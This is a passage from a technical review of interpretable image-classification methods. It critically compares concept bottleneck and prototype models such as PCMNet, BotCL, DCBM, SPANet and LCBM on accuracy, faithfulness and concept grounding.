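where a penalty keeps W₁ sparse and g is a vector of features from outside the K parts. Alehdaghi and colleagues include g so as not to lose useful evidence that belongs to no shared part. But this means PCMNet is not a concept bottleneck model as defined earlier. A person who corrects every score in z still leaves g untouched, and the penalty on W₁ doesn't limit how much the classifier relies on g.

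PCMNet can also merge similar concepts, within a class or across classes, using hierarchical clustering. On Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 car models, it reached 90.2% accuracy with the full list of 3,092 concepts. Accuracy fell to 86.2% when one of the milder settings reduced the list to 1,657 concepts, and to 74.7% when the most aggressive setting reduced it to 454. Alehdaghi and colleagues describe the effect of moderate merging as minimal, but the four-point drop is larger than the gap between PCMNet and PIP-Net on this dataset.

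### Comparing PCMNet with ProtoPNet and PIP-Net

| Results from Alehdaghi and colleagues | ProtoPNet | PIP-Net | PCMNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Cars | 84.5% | 86.5% | 90.2% |
| Accuracy, CUB | 81.4% | 82.0% | 85.1% |
| Drop after deleting the top concept, Cars | 9.3 | 9.4 | 59.3 |
| Drop after deleting the top five, Cars | 80.1 | 93.2 | 91.7 |
| Drop after deleting the top concept, CUB | 9.4 | 9.4 | 54.3 |
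| Drop after deleting the top five, CUB | 75.5 | 89.8 | 89.8 |
| Similarity of concept scores within a class, CUB | 51.5 | 42.3 | 57.4 |
| Similarity of concept scores between classes, CUB | 10.2 | 15.6 | 3.4 |
| Agreement across data subsets, CUB | 63.6 | 65.9 | 68.5 |

PCMNet's lead in accuracy depends partly on the backbone. A preprint of the paper, *Beyond Patches* (2025), also compares PCMNet with PIP-Net on a ConvNeXt backbone, which reached 88.5% on Cars and 85.0% on CUB. The final version leaves out that comparison and adds ProtoViT, a prototype network built on a vision transformer, which beat PCMNet on Cars with 91.8%.

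The deletion rows are the paper's measure of faithfulness. Alehdaghi and colleagues remove the concepts that contribute most to a prediction and record how far the output falls. They describe this as both a drop in confidence and a drop in accuracy, but it can't be a plain drop in accuracy, since PIP-Net's drop of 93.2 on Cars is larger than its accuracy. The test covers only the step from concept scores to prediction. A large drop after deleting one concept shows that the decision depends heavily on that concept, but not that the explanation is faithful. In the preprint, reducing the number of parts from nine to four raised the one-concept drop on Cars from 55 to 80, which the preprint attributes to the model relying on fewer, more influential concepts.

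The paper uses "consistency" to mean the similarity of concept scores within and between classes, which doesn't involve matching prototypes to body parts. Its between-class score favours models whose classes have little in common, so it penalises shared concepts such as "black bill", as ProtoPNet's separation loss does. "Stability" means agreement between concept scores from ten subsets of the data, which is closer to reproducibility than to resistance to small changes in an image.

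For the occlusion test, Alehdaghi and colleagues covered a rectangle around the centre of each model's most active concept. They report that with 30% of the image covered, PCMNet's accuracy was 7.2% higher than that of the patch-based networks. It already led by about three to six points on uncovered images, so much of the advantage doesn't come from handling occlusion. According to the preprint, PCMNet's training augmentations also included random erasing, which prepares a model for this test by blanking out parts of the training images. A fair comparison therefore needs baselines trained the same way.

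Alehdaghi and colleagues attribute the robustness to complementary part concepts that can stand in for a hidden one. This can be true even though deleting a single concept causes a drop of more than 50, because the network can recompute every part from what remains visible when a headlight is covered, but not when a score is deleted. The occlusion result is still ambiguous as evidence of grounding. If a prediction survives when its displayed region is covered, the network may have useful backup concepts, or the region may never have mattered much.

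### How many concepts, and who can name them

Before training BotCL, a researcher has to choose how many concepts it will learn. *Supplementary Materials of Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023) reports that, in tests on 50 bird species, accuracy was highest with 150 concepts and training failed with 300 or more. Wang and colleagues list this need for tuning as a limitation.

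With PCMNet, the researcher chooses the number of parts, and the clustering determines how many variants each part has. The researcher still influences the number of variants through the clustering settings and the amount of merging. In the preprint, eight parts worked best for cars and seven for birds. If the final version also used eight parts for cars, its 3,092 concepts come to about two variants per part for each car model.

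Any class can use any BotCL concept. PCMNet's classes share parts, but each concept comes from a cluster within a single class. Two car models with the same square headlights can therefore produce two concepts unless merging combines them. The classifier can give either concept a weight for either car, but the concept list doesn't identify them as the same property.

This matters a lot for naming the concepts. For BotCL, a person looks at the images with the highest scores for each of 50 concepts, finds what the attended regions have in common, and writes a name that applies to every class. Even then, the right name may not describe anything visible. On handwritten digits, one concept seems to represent the absence of the circle that would turn a 7 into a 9, because switching it off makes the decoder draw the circle. PCMNet's parts would take only a few minutes to name, but its variants number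 in the thousands, and many would presumably need the same name.

### What supports the claim of meaningful concepts

Wang and colleagues tested BotCL on artificial images in which the relevant content is known. Each image contains some of 15 shapes, and combinations of five of those shapes determine the classes. They matched each of the five shapes to one concept, then measured completeness and purity. Completeness is how often the concept's region covers its matched shape. Purity here is the concept's coverage of its matched shape as a share of its coverage of all five.

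| With 15 concepts | Completeness | Purity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BotCL | 0.925 | 0.744 | 99.8% |
| k-means clusters of backbone features | 0.816 | 0.978 | 74.7% |

Plain clustering gave purer concepts than BotCL, but they were much less useful for classification. BotCL often used one concept for several shapes. The class labels may encourage this. One class, for example, consists of images containing either of two shapes, so a concept that responds to both is ideal for recognising it. PIP-Net's designers worried about the same problem in their example of suns and dogs.

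The best evidence on photographs comes from a study with human participants. Wang and colleagues trained BotCL with 20 concepts on 50 bird species and showed each concept's attention maps to 30 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants described the concept by choosing a body part, a colour, a texture, an action and a background from fixed lists, or answered "None of them". They found something to describe 87% of the time, compared with 95% for concepts the researchers had marked by hand and 21% for random scribbles. Agreement between participants was 0.53 for BotCL's concepts, 0.60 for the hand-marked concepts and 0.20 for the scribbles.

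These results suggest that people can see a pattern in most of BotCL's concepts. They don't show which property the network uses, because a participant looking at a black wing had to report both the wing and the colour. The evidence that the concepts differ from each other is weaker. BotCL scored 0.549 on the study's measure of overlap, where lower is better. That is closer to the score for random scribbles (0.574) than to the score for hand-marked concepts (0.512). The supplement also shows that answers clustered around "wing", "leg", "black" and "perching".

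Alehdaghi and colleagues support their claim that PCMNet learns semantic concepts with example pictures and a plot. They illustrate a prediction of "Dodge Durango" with phrases such as "lofty fenders" and "square-shaped lights", but PCMNet didn't produce these words, and the paper reports no study of whether other people would choose them. The plot, a two-dimensional projection of the part vectors, shows separate clusters for different parts. The centre-clustering loss trains the vectors to separate, so this separation confirms that training worked but gives little evidence of what the clusters mean.

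Part annotations would provide a better test, and PDiscoNet, the network that PCMNet builds on, has been tested against them. *PDiscoNet* reports an error of 9.12% when predicting the positions of CUB's annotated body parts from four discovered parts. On a scale where 100 is perfect, its agreement with annotated parts was about 76 on photographs of faces but only 41 on the more varied objects of PartImageNet. Many part-discovery methods assume that parts are compact and appear once per image, which *PDiscoFormer* (2024) criticises as too restrictive. A car's wheels or a bird's all-over streaking would not fit that assumption well.

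PDiscoNet's scores don't apply to PCMNet, which drops one of PDiscoNet's loss terms and adds the centre-clustering loss. The same test would be easy to run on PCMNet's bird parts because CUB includes the part positions. It would show whether a part corresponds to the bill, but not whether its variants separate hooked bills from straight ones. CUB's attribute labels, though noisy, would be a reasonable start for testing that.

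## DCBM: clustering cropped regions into concepts

The Data-efficient Concept Bottleneck Model (*DCBM*; Prasse, Knab and colleagues, 2025) discovers concepts before learning the classes, whereas BotCL and PCMNet do both together. An existing segmentation or detection model proposes regions, and a clustering algorithm groups them into concepts. A classifier then learns the classes. CLIP can name each concept, but the classifier doesn't use the names.

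### From crops to a classifier

The algorithm has six steps:

1. Pick 50 random training images per class. CUB has fewer than that, so DCBM uses all of its training photographs.
2. Run a segmentation or detection model on each image and crop the bounding box around every region it finds. One photograph can yield crops of the whole bird, its legs and the branch.
3. Embed each crop with CLIP's image encoder, whose weights stay fixed.
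4. Group the crop vectors with k-means, usually into 2,048 clusters. This algorithm assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres, recomputes the centres and repeats until the groups settle.
5. Take the centre of each cluster as a concept. This vector is the prototype.
6. Score every training image against every concept, then fit a linear classifier to the scores, with a penalty on the size of its weights to encourage sparsity.

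Clustering ignores class labels, so the bills of a gull and a tern can end up in the same concept, and the classifier can use that concept for any class. The clusters don't always isolate one property, though. Prasse and colleagues show one CUB cluster of legs and another of birds perched vertically on tree trunks. The second could represent the bird, its posture or the trunk.

The crops are rectangles, so a crop of a leg also includes whatever is behind the leg. Removing this background changed accuracy on CUB by at most 1.2 points with the largest CLIP model, ViT-L/14, and not always in the same direction. The choice of cluster centre mattered more. With regions from SAM and the smaller ResNet-50 version of CLIP, accuracy on CUB was 57.6% with the median and 48.6% with the mean. Prasse and colleagues adopted the median for their standard setup.

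The limit of 50 images per class applies only to finding concepts, while the classifier trains on the full training set. When Prasse and colleagues limited both stages to 50 images per class, accuracy fell from about 77% to 75% on ImageNet and from 52% to 46% on Places365, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

### How an image gets its scores

For an image x with CLIP embedding f(x), the score for a concept with vector c is

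a(x) = ⟨f(x), c⟩ / ‖c‖²,

where ⟨f(x), c⟩ is the dot product and ‖c‖ is the length of c. Suppose f(x) = (0.6, 0.8). For c = (1, 0), the dot product is 0.6 and the squared length is 1, so the score is 0.6. For c = (0.5, 0.5), the dot product is 0.7 and the squared length is 0.5, so the score is 1.4.

The second concept scores higher partly because it points in nearly the same direction as the image, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 compared with 0.6 for the first. The rest of the difference comes from its length, since a vector of length 1 in the same direction would score only 0.99.

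This can matter when the centre is an average. Two crops with nothing in common could have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose mean is (0.5, 0.5). If all crop vectors have the same length, a cluster of dissimilar crops has a shorter mean than a cluster of similar ones, so the formula inflates the dissimilar cluster's scores. The classifier can compensate with a smaller weight, but the penalty in step 6 is lower for smaller weights, so it slightly favours these mixed concepts.

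### Accuracy, and what drives it

All results below use CLIP's ViT-L/14 backbone. SAM2 is a newer version of SAM, Mask R-CNN finds whole objects, and Grounding DINO detects things named in a text prompt, here a list of object parts. CDM learns which text concepts in a set are relevant to each image. Like PCBM-ReD in *Concepts from Representations* by Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), DN-CBM finds concepts without region prototypes. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each embedding as a combination of a few learned vectors.

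| Accuracy reported by Prasse and colleagues | ImageNet | Places365 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on CLIP embeddings | 83.9% | 55.4% | 85.7% |
| CLIP without further training | 75.3% | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Label-free CBM | – | 49.4% | 80.1% |
| CDM | 83.4% | 55.2% | – |
| DN-CBM | 83.6% | 55.6% | – |
| DCBM with SAM2 | 77.9% | 52.1% | 81.8% |
| DCBM with Grounding DINO | 77.4% | 52.2% | 81.3% |
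| DCBM with Mask R-CNN | 77.8% | 52.1% | 82.4% |

Prasse and colleagues emphasise that DCBM has the highest CUB accuracy of the CBMs they compare, and suggest that concepts taken from the dataset suit fine-grained classes. But the comparison is limited, because the table has no CUB result for CDM or DN-CBM. With the smaller ViT-B/16 backbone, for which they do list CDM, CDM reached 79.5% and the best DCBM 76.7%. With ResNet-50, CDM reached 72.3% and DCBM 64.6%. DCBM depends heavily on a good backbone. On ImageNet, its ResNet-50 version reached 58.7%, slightly below the 59.6% that CLIP achieves without further training.

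DCBM also beat BotCL on the first 200 ImageNet classes, by 84.7% to 79.5%, although Prasse and colleagues caution that the two models have different backbones.

The choice of segmenter made little difference with ViT-L/14. The number of clusters mattered more, especially with weaker backbones. These are the CUB results with Mask R-CNN regions:

| Clusters | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
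| 128 | 55.0% | 74.2% | 80.0% |
| 256 | 61.9% | 76.8% | 82.3% |
| 512 | 62.5% | 77.8% | 83.2% |
| 1,024 | 65.5% | 77.6% | 83.3% |
| 2,048 | 65.7% | 77.4% | 83.3% |

Prasse and colleagues interpret the rise as a benefit of finer-grained concepts, but it could also occur simply because more concepts retain more of the CLIP embedding. Every DCBM score is a linear function of that embedding, so the argument from Tapli and colleagues about linear CBMs applies here too. A ViT-L/14 embedding has 768 entries. With 128 concepts, the scores preserve at most 128 independent directions of that space, whereas 2,048 concepts can preserve all 768. Only the penalty on the weights then limits the classifier, regardless of what the crops show. This would also explain why quite different segmenters give nearly the same accuracy. A simple test of how much the crops contribute would be to replace the cluster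 centres with random vectors.

The default penalty is also rather weak. When Prasse and colleagues made it 100 times stronger, accuracy on CUB with SAM2 regions fell from 82.2% to 72.0%. So at the default setting, much of the accuracy presumably depends on many small weights that a list of the top five concepts leaves out. Prasse and colleagues suggest increasing sparsity to make the model easier to interpret.

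Better evidence for the concepts comes from ImageNet-R, which shows 200 of the ImageNet classes as paintings, embroidery, cartoons and other renditions. Prasse and colleagues trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested on these pictures:

| Error rate | Same 200 classes, photographs | ImageNet-R | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DN-CBM | 16.4% | 55.2% | 38.8 points |
| DCBM with SAM2 | 21.1% | 48.5% | 27.4 points |
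| DCBM with Grounding DINO | 22.6% | 47.2% | 24.6 points |
| DCBM with Mask R-CNN | 22.2% | 44.6% | 22.4 points |

DCBM makes more mistakes than DN-CBM on photographs but fewer on renditions, so its smaller increase in error isn't just due to a higher starting error. Still, the two models differ in more than the source of their concepts; for instance, DN-CBM has more of them. A plain linear classifier on the same embeddings would have shown how much of DCBM's robustness comes from CLIP.

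### The case for concepts made of pictures

Label-free CBMs rely on comparing images with phrases, but image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of CLIP space, a separation known as the modality gap. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) measures this gap as the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding.

Prasse and colleagues argue that an image classifier should therefore use concepts made from images. DCBM compares an image with an average of other images, so the comparison doesn't cross the gap between image and text embeddings. The concepts also come from the dataset itself, so DCBM doesn't need a language model to describe what distinguishes two species of tern, and it can work in domains where nobody has written useful descriptions.

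There is good reason to distrust scores based on phrases. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared bird photographs of the same class with and without a given body part in view. The average CLIP score for the part's name was 15.58 when the part was visible and 15.61 when it wasn't. For a class that lacked the part, it was 12.73. In half of their comparisons, the photographs with the part out of view scored higher than those showing it. The score seems to depend on what is usually associated with the class.

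Using pictures as concepts doesn't remove this problem. In one of Prasse and colleagues' examples, DCBM correctly recognises an ambulance, but its top concepts have names such as "med", "police", "kit" and "injection", and the second most important one shows a stethoscope. None of these things is visible in the photograph. CLIP places ambulances near medical equipment, and this association affects comparisons between two images as well as comparisons between an image and a phrase.

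### Whether naming brings the gap back

To name a concept, DCBM embeds a list of common English words with CLIP's text encoder and picks the word with the highest cosine similarity to the concept vector. This comparison crosses the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings. A bad name can't affect the prediction, because the classifier doesn't use it, but it can mislead someone reading the explanation.

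A decomposition in *Hide and Seek* (2026) helps to show what can go wrong. It treats each embedding as the average for its modality plus an offset specific to the concept. Write a DCBM concept as c = m + v, where m is the average image embedding, and a word as w = n + u, where n is the average text embedding. Then

c · w = m · n + v · n + m · u + v · u.

For a given concept, the first two terms are the same for every word, so they don't affect which word is chosen. The last term is the match that naming is supposed to find. The third term, m · u, is a problem because it depends on the word but not on the concept, so it raises some words' scores for every concept.

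Suppose a concept shows bills, and v · u is 0.10 for "bill" and 0.08 for "feather". If m · u is 0.01 for "bill" and 0.04 for "feather", the totals are 0.11 and 0.12, and the concept gets the name "feather". These numbers are invented, and the example ignores the division by vector lengths in cosine similarity. The same 0.04 would be added to the total for "feather" with all 2,048 concepts.

Subtracting the average image embedding from every concept vector would remove this bonus. *Hide and Seek* similarly corrects text embeddings by subtracting their average, which it estimates from a large set of generic words. However, *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) found that such shifts close the distance between the average image and text embeddings but leave the difference between the two distributions almost unchanged. In *When Modality Gap Reduction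 Fails* (2026), moving the averages closer together eventually reduced classification accuracy, and a few labels received a disproportionate share of the predictions. The equivalent in DCBM would be one word naming an unusually large number of concepts, which is easy to detect by counting the concepts each word names.

A learned correction may work better. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) trained a linear map on the text embeddings, which narrowed the gap on three of four datasets.

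DCBM names each concept with the nearest word in its list, however poor the match, and a list of single words can't express "hooked bill". *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier naming methods for using vocabularies too limited for fine-grained concepts. Some of DCBM's names are odd. One concept behind a correct prediction of a hockey scene is named "thirds", which Prasse and colleagues connect to the game's three periods. Two concepts for a bathroom scene are both named "shower", but one shows a shower and the other a door. Prasse and colleagues advise readers to give the picture more weight than the word. This is sensible, but it leaves readers with much the same task as BotCL's users.

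### Removing a concept with a word

Text does influence predictions when a user removes concepts by typing a word such as "stone". DCBM deletes every concept whose cosine similarity with the word exceeds a threshold, then retrains the classifier on the remaining concepts. This could be useful if, for example, a model recognised gulls by the rocks they stand on.

Prasse and colleagues tried this on CUB. Accuracy stayed at 81.8% after they removed the "stone" concepts and rose by 0.4 points after they removed the "gull" concepts. The example explanations for a gull no longer included the deleted concepts, which they take as evidence that the intervention worked.

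The deletion certainly changes the explanation, but it is less clear whether the model stops using stones. If the remaining concepts still span most of the embedding space, the classifier can rebuild the "stone" direction by combining them, and the top five concepts wouldn't reveal it. One would expect unchanged accuracy in that case, but also if stones had never mattered. Testing the retrained model on gulls with and without stones in the picture would help distinguish between these two cases.

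The threshold also has to be right, but a particular value has no obvious meaning because the similarity between a word and a picture includes the offset between modalities. The choice of word may also matter. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) warns that small changes in wording can shift a text embedding enough to change a decision, even when the meaning stays the same.

### Where in the photograph is the concept?

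DCBM uses regions only to define its concepts. At test time, CLIP encodes the whole photograph as one vector, with no segmentation, and DCBM compares that vector with all 2,048 concepts. A user may see a crop of a bird's legs next to a prediction, but that crop comes from the training images. The score measures how closely the photograph as a whole resembles such crops in CLIP space.

Unlike ProtoPNet, DCBM does not provide a best-matching position in the image, so Wittenmayer and colleagues list it among the models that have only image-level concepts, without spatial grounding. Prasse and colleagues apply a separate method, Grad-CAM, afterwards to find which part of a photograph raised a score.

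They evaluate the resulting heatmaps with the Grid Pointing Game. They place a test image in a 2 × 2 grid with three random images from other classes, then compute a Grad-CAM map over the whole grid for each of the test image's top five concepts. If a concept responds to something in the test image, its map should be brightest in that image's quarter. A map unrelated to the content would have 25% of its total there on average.

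| SAM2 regions, ResNet-50 | Chance | Places365 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the heatmap in the correct quarter | 25% | 65.2% | 34.0% |
| Brightest point in the correct quarter | 25% | 65.5% | 34.5% |

The second row is uncertain, because Prasse and colleagues give 70% and 50% for the same measure in their discussion of the results. They also report a Gini index of 0.47 for Places365 and 0.36 for CUB, but this only measures how concentrated the heatmap is, so a map concentrated on the wrong image would still score well.

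The Places365 result is fairly convincing at this coarse level. On CUB, about two thirds of the heatmap falls on the wrong birds. Prasse and colleagues point out that species share features such as beaks, so a beak concept should respond to several birds in the grid. That is a fair defence, but it means a low score could come from either a good shared concept or a badly localised one.

A high score wouldn't be strong evidence that the concepts match parts either, because the heatmap for a leg concept only has to fall within the correct quarter. It could highlight the water behind the bird and still pass. CUB's part positions would allow a stricter check of whether the heatmap highlights the legs. The test also used ResNet-50, the weakest backbone, while the example explanations and the best accuracy figures come from ViT-L/14.

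Prasse and colleagues acknowledge that DCBM can base decisions on concepts that are absent from the image. They suggest checking concepts automatically with an image-tagging model, or grounding them with attention as BotCL does. A tagging model could flag the stethoscope in the ambulance example, but the check would depend on the concept's name.

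## SPANet, ProtoCBM and LCBM: tying prototypes to words

DCBM scores a whole photograph, so one of its concepts can score highly without being visible anywhere in it. Ordinary CBMs often predict the right concept from the wrong part of the image. ProtoCBM, SPANet and LCBM use prototypes to tie concept words to the parts they describe. ProtoCBM relies on human concept labels. SPANet learns the parts and then finds words for them, while LCBM starts with a list of words and looks for matching parts.

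### Right concept, wrong part

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning that CBMs may predict a concept without using the part of the image it describes. They trained CBMs on CUB and drew saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output, for individual concepts. For "wing pattern", the maps covered the whole bird. For "leg color", none of three saliency methods highlighted the leg. The models had predicted these concepts correctly, so wrong predictions don't explain the maps.

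The same happened in independently trained models, whose concept scores get no feedback about the class. The voted labels are a likely reason, because with them a bird's head predicts its wing-pattern label as well as the wing does.

Margeloiu and colleagues also suspected that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. Removing the relevant part from the photograph is a more direct test. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) give an example in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*. An ordinary CBM gave "gray forehead" a probability of 86.4% for a photograph of a bird, but Grad-CAM highlighted the bird's underside. After they removed the head from the picture, the probability was still 82.7%.

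### Scoring where a concept comes from

One bird is only an illustration, so Huang and colleagues defined a concept trustworthiness score that covers a whole dataset:

1. Draw a map of where the concept's score comes from. For ordinary CBMs, this is a Grad-CAM map or something similar.
2. Enlarge the map to the size of the photograph and place a box of fixed size around its highest point.
3. Count 1 if the annotated part lies inside the box, and 0 otherwise.
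4. Average over the photographs that contain the concept, then over all concepts.

If "gray forehead" passes in three of four photographs and "striped wing" in one of four, their averages are 0.75 and 0.25, and the trustworthiness score is the mean of the two, 0.5. Huang and colleagues first crop every object and scale it to a standard size. Otherwise, a single box could cover most of a small bird, and nearly every concept would pass.

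The score uses only the map's highest point, so a map that spreads over the whole bird passes if its peak happens to fall on the right part. Huang and colleagues also use different kinds of maps for different models: attribution maps, from methods such as Grad-CAM, for earlier CBMs and prototype maps for their own. A difference in scores could therefore come partly from how the maps are made.

### ProtoCBM: from prototypes to labelled concepts

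Huang and colleagues suspect that average pooling causes the problem, because it mixes features from every part of the image before the model predicts any concept. Their model, ProtoCBM, replaces this step with ProtoPNet's prototype comparisons and max pooling. A linear layer turns the similarities into concept scores, and the classifier predicts the class from those scores alone.

ProtoCBM trains named concept scores on human labels, but its prototypes have no names. To show which part of an image led to the score for "gray forehead", Huang and colleagues average the similarity maps of the few prototypes with the largest weights for that concept. Training requires no location labels.

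Max pooling by itself doesn't force the right choice. If gray-foreheaded birds in the training set usually have white bellies, the linear layer can still give a belly prototype a large weight for "gray forehead". There is also the older problem that a feature at the position of the head may contain information from elsewhere. ProtoCBM adds three losses to address these problems:

- Cross-layer alignment compares the last feature map with an earlier one, which is closer to the pixels. If two positions have similar features in the earlier map, they should also have similar features in the last one. The loss makes this comparison at several scales, since two eyes look alike up close while a head and a wing differ at a larger scale.
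- Cross-image alignment matches the feature map of a photograph with that of an altered copy.
- Prediction alignment encourages the regions of the prototypes behind a concept to agree.

Huang and colleagues report that ProtoCBM improved trustworthiness by a large margin on five datasets and with ten backbones, and was more accurate than earlier models. The alignment losses encourage a sensible spatial layout, but they don't limit which pixels can influence a feature. So a higher trustworthiness score shows that the map peaks in a better place, but not that the evidence comes from there.

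### SPANet: from parts to words

*Interpretable Object Recognition by Semantic Prototype Analysis* (Wan, Wang and Chen, 2024) introduces SPANet (Semantic Prototype Analysis Network), which is essentially a ProtoPNet built on CLIP. SPANet keeps ProtoPNet's class-specific prototypes, similarity formula, and clustering and separation losses. The main change is in the top layers of CLIP's image encoder, which Wan and colleagues modify to produce a grid of patch features in the same space as text. They can then compare a part prototype directly with a phrase such as "black nape" and use the phrase as the prototype's tag.

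DCBM also picks names by similarity in CLIP space, but SPANet first adapts CLIP to the subject. It does this in two ways. The first is ordinary CLIP training on photographs of birds and their captions. The second uses a list of concepts for each photograph. For a concept a with text vector t(a), SPANet finds the best-matching patch:

s(a) = max over positions (u, v) of cosine(z(u, v), t(a)).

A contrastive loss then raises s(a) for concepts on the photograph's list and lowers it for the others. For CUB, the list consists of the 112 voted attributes. For Stanford Cars, GPT-4 wrote the captions and a set of 20 concepts.

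This training doesn't constrain where a concept is detected. If a species has a black tail, any patch can supply the maximum for "black tail", and a patch from the head works if it identifies the species. Wan and colleagues show several tags in the wrong place, including "blue forehead" and "multi-color tail", and attribute such errors to weak supervision of part locations.

An explanation in the paper shows how little the words affect the class score. SPANet recognises a Parakeet Auklet, and three of its prototypes contribute as follows:

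| Tag | Squared distance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| black nape | 0.0177 | 4.044 |
| white belly | 0.0401 | 3.254 |
| bill shorter than head | 0.0419 | 3.212 |

With ε = 0.0001 and a class weight of about 1, ProtoPNet's similarity formula reproduces all three contributions from the distances alone. The decision uses the prototypes but not their names, so replacing "black nape" with "red foot" would change the explanation without changing the score. A user also can't correct "black nape" once for all species, because the tag belongs to one prototype of one species.

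Training with language made SPANet more accurate. With a ResNet-50 backbone, it reached 78.5% accuracy on CUB without captions or concept lists, 79.7% with captions, 79.6% with concept lists and 81.7% with both. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 84.5%. Adapting CLIP seems essential, since accuracy was only 53.9% with a frozen backbone. Both models did better with a ViT-B/16 transformer backbone, where SPANet reached 87.2% and the ordinary classifier 89.4%.

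### Do the words help people?

Wan and colleagues asked 15 participants, from ordinary users to experts, to choose the most convincing of three explanations for bird photographs:

| Share of choices | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree | SPANet | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPANet without tags | 36% | 17% | 33% | 14% |
| SPANet with tags | 37% | 13% | 43% | 7% |

Simple tags such as "color: black", which don't name a part, raised SPANet's share by ten points. In an additional test, Wan and colleagues used more specific tags such as "tail color: black", some of which named the wrong part, and SPANet's share fell by about ten points, to roughly where it stood without tags. Participants said that even a partly wrong tag greatly reduced their trust.

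So people liked the words most when they gave the least information about location. This is a problem for visual grounding, which aims to link words to specific parts of an image. The study also measures which explanation people find convincing, and a plausible tag can be convincing even if it is unrelated to why the network matched the patch.

Other methods use language earlier, during prototype training. *Align2Concept* (2024) aligns visual prototypes with textual concepts. *PRISM* (Yu and Yang, 2026) uses text descriptions to compute which regions of an image matter, then trains class-specific prototypes to activate in those regions. It also constrains each prototype to be compact and separate from the others. PRISM doesn't model explicit concepts, so the text guides where a prototype activates but doesn't necessarily provide a name for it.

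### LCBM: from words to parts

*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (LCBM; Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of named concepts and assigns each one exactly one prototype before training, so no prototype has to be named afterwards.

GPT-4o supplies most of the list. For CUB, Jeon and colleagues chose 12 part words, such as "beak", "wing" and "feather", and asked GPT-4o for the possible colours, patterns and shapes of each. They combined the answers into phrases such as "striped black head", had it match the phrases to species, and dropped any that fitted no species. They used a similar method for cars and for animals from ImageNet. For photographs of skin diseases, GPT-4o listed the visible features of each disease.

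The part of LCBM that makes predictions is an ordinary CBM. A ResNet-50 backbone turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of features. LCBM averages the 49 feature vectors, a linear layer turns the average into one score per concept, and another linear layer turns the concept scores into class scores. The prototypes affect this model only through training, which works like this for CUB:

1. **Score the patches.** Crop a patch around each of the 49 grid cells and compute its CLIP similarity to every concept phrase. The cells are 32 pixels wide, but the patches are 56 pixels wide and overlap, because very small patches are hard for CLIP to identify.
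2. **Make a shortlist.** For each patch, keep the seven concepts with the highest CLIP scores.
3. **Train an auxiliary classifier.** Compare each cell's feature with the prototypes of its seven shortlisted concepts. Turn the similarities into weights that add up to 1, and take the weighted average of the prototypes. Then average over all cells and predict the species from the result.
4. **Draw a map for each concept.** At each cell, keep only the three shortlisted prototypes most similar to the cell's feature. The cells where "black beak" survives, with their similarities, form the map for "black beak".
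5. **Pull the concept score towards the map.** Penalise the main model if the score for "black beak" comes from other cells.

The auxiliary classifier in step 3 gets information about the image only from how the image's cells weight the prototypes, so it can classify well only if the prototypes capture recurring, informative details. CLIP's shortlist limits which details each prototype can learn. Without the shortlist, the prototype for "black beak" could just as easily represent a striped tail.

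### Pulling influence into place

For step 5, LCBM needs to know how much each cell influences a concept score. Jeon and colleagues multiply the cell's feature by the average gradient of the score. In this architecture, the formula simplifies to

V(k, cell) = wₖ · F(cell) / 49,

where F(cell) is the feature at that cell and wₖ is the weight vector for concept k. Added over the 49 cells, these values equal the concept score apart from a constant. Average pooling therefore mixes the cells but still allows an exact account of how much each one contributed. This somewhat weakens the suspicion that pooling causes mislocated concepts. Pooling lets a concept use any cell, but training can still discourage it from using the wrong ones.

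A softmax turns both the influence values and the prototype map into shares v and m that add up to 1 over the cells. The localisation loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

L_local = sum over concepts and cells of v × log(v / m).

Suppose an image has four cells, and the prototype map for "black beak" is (0.50, 0.48, 0.01, 0.01). If the influence is (0.90, 0.10, 0, 0), the loss is 0.37. Spreading the influence evenly, at 0.25 per cell, raises the loss to 1.27. The loss therefore penalizes influence from cells where the map is near zero much more than it penalizes ignoring most of one beak cell.

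The full loss is L_class + αL_local + βL_aux, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1 for CUB. L_class is the main model's classification loss, and L_aux is the auxiliary classifier's.

None of the three terms compares a concept score with a label for whether the concept is present. The softmax in L_local also discards the overall level of influence, since adding the same amount to every cell leaves v unchanged. LCBM thus learns directly where in the image the "black beak" score should come from, but only indirectly how high it should be. This indirect learning is plausible because the same weights wₖ apply to every image, so weights that favour black beaks over other parts should also give higher totals to images with black beaks. Whether it works well enough has to be tested.

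### The prototypes are absent from the decision

LCBM computes its concept scores from the averaged features, so deleting all of its prototypes after training would not change any prediction. A user can still compare a photograph with the "black beak" prototype and display the match, but that similarity isn't used to calculate the "black beak" score.

| | Where the names come from | What has a name | Prototype similarities in the decision? |
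|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoCBM | Human labels | Concept scores | Yes |
| SPANet | Human attributes or GPT-4 | Prototypes | Yes |
| LCBM | GPT-4o | Prototypes and concept scores | No |

The usual argument for prototype networks, that the displayed comparison is a step in the calculation, doesn't apply to LCBM. LCBM's explanation can still be correct, since V accounts for the score directly, and a teacher can improve a model without being part of it.

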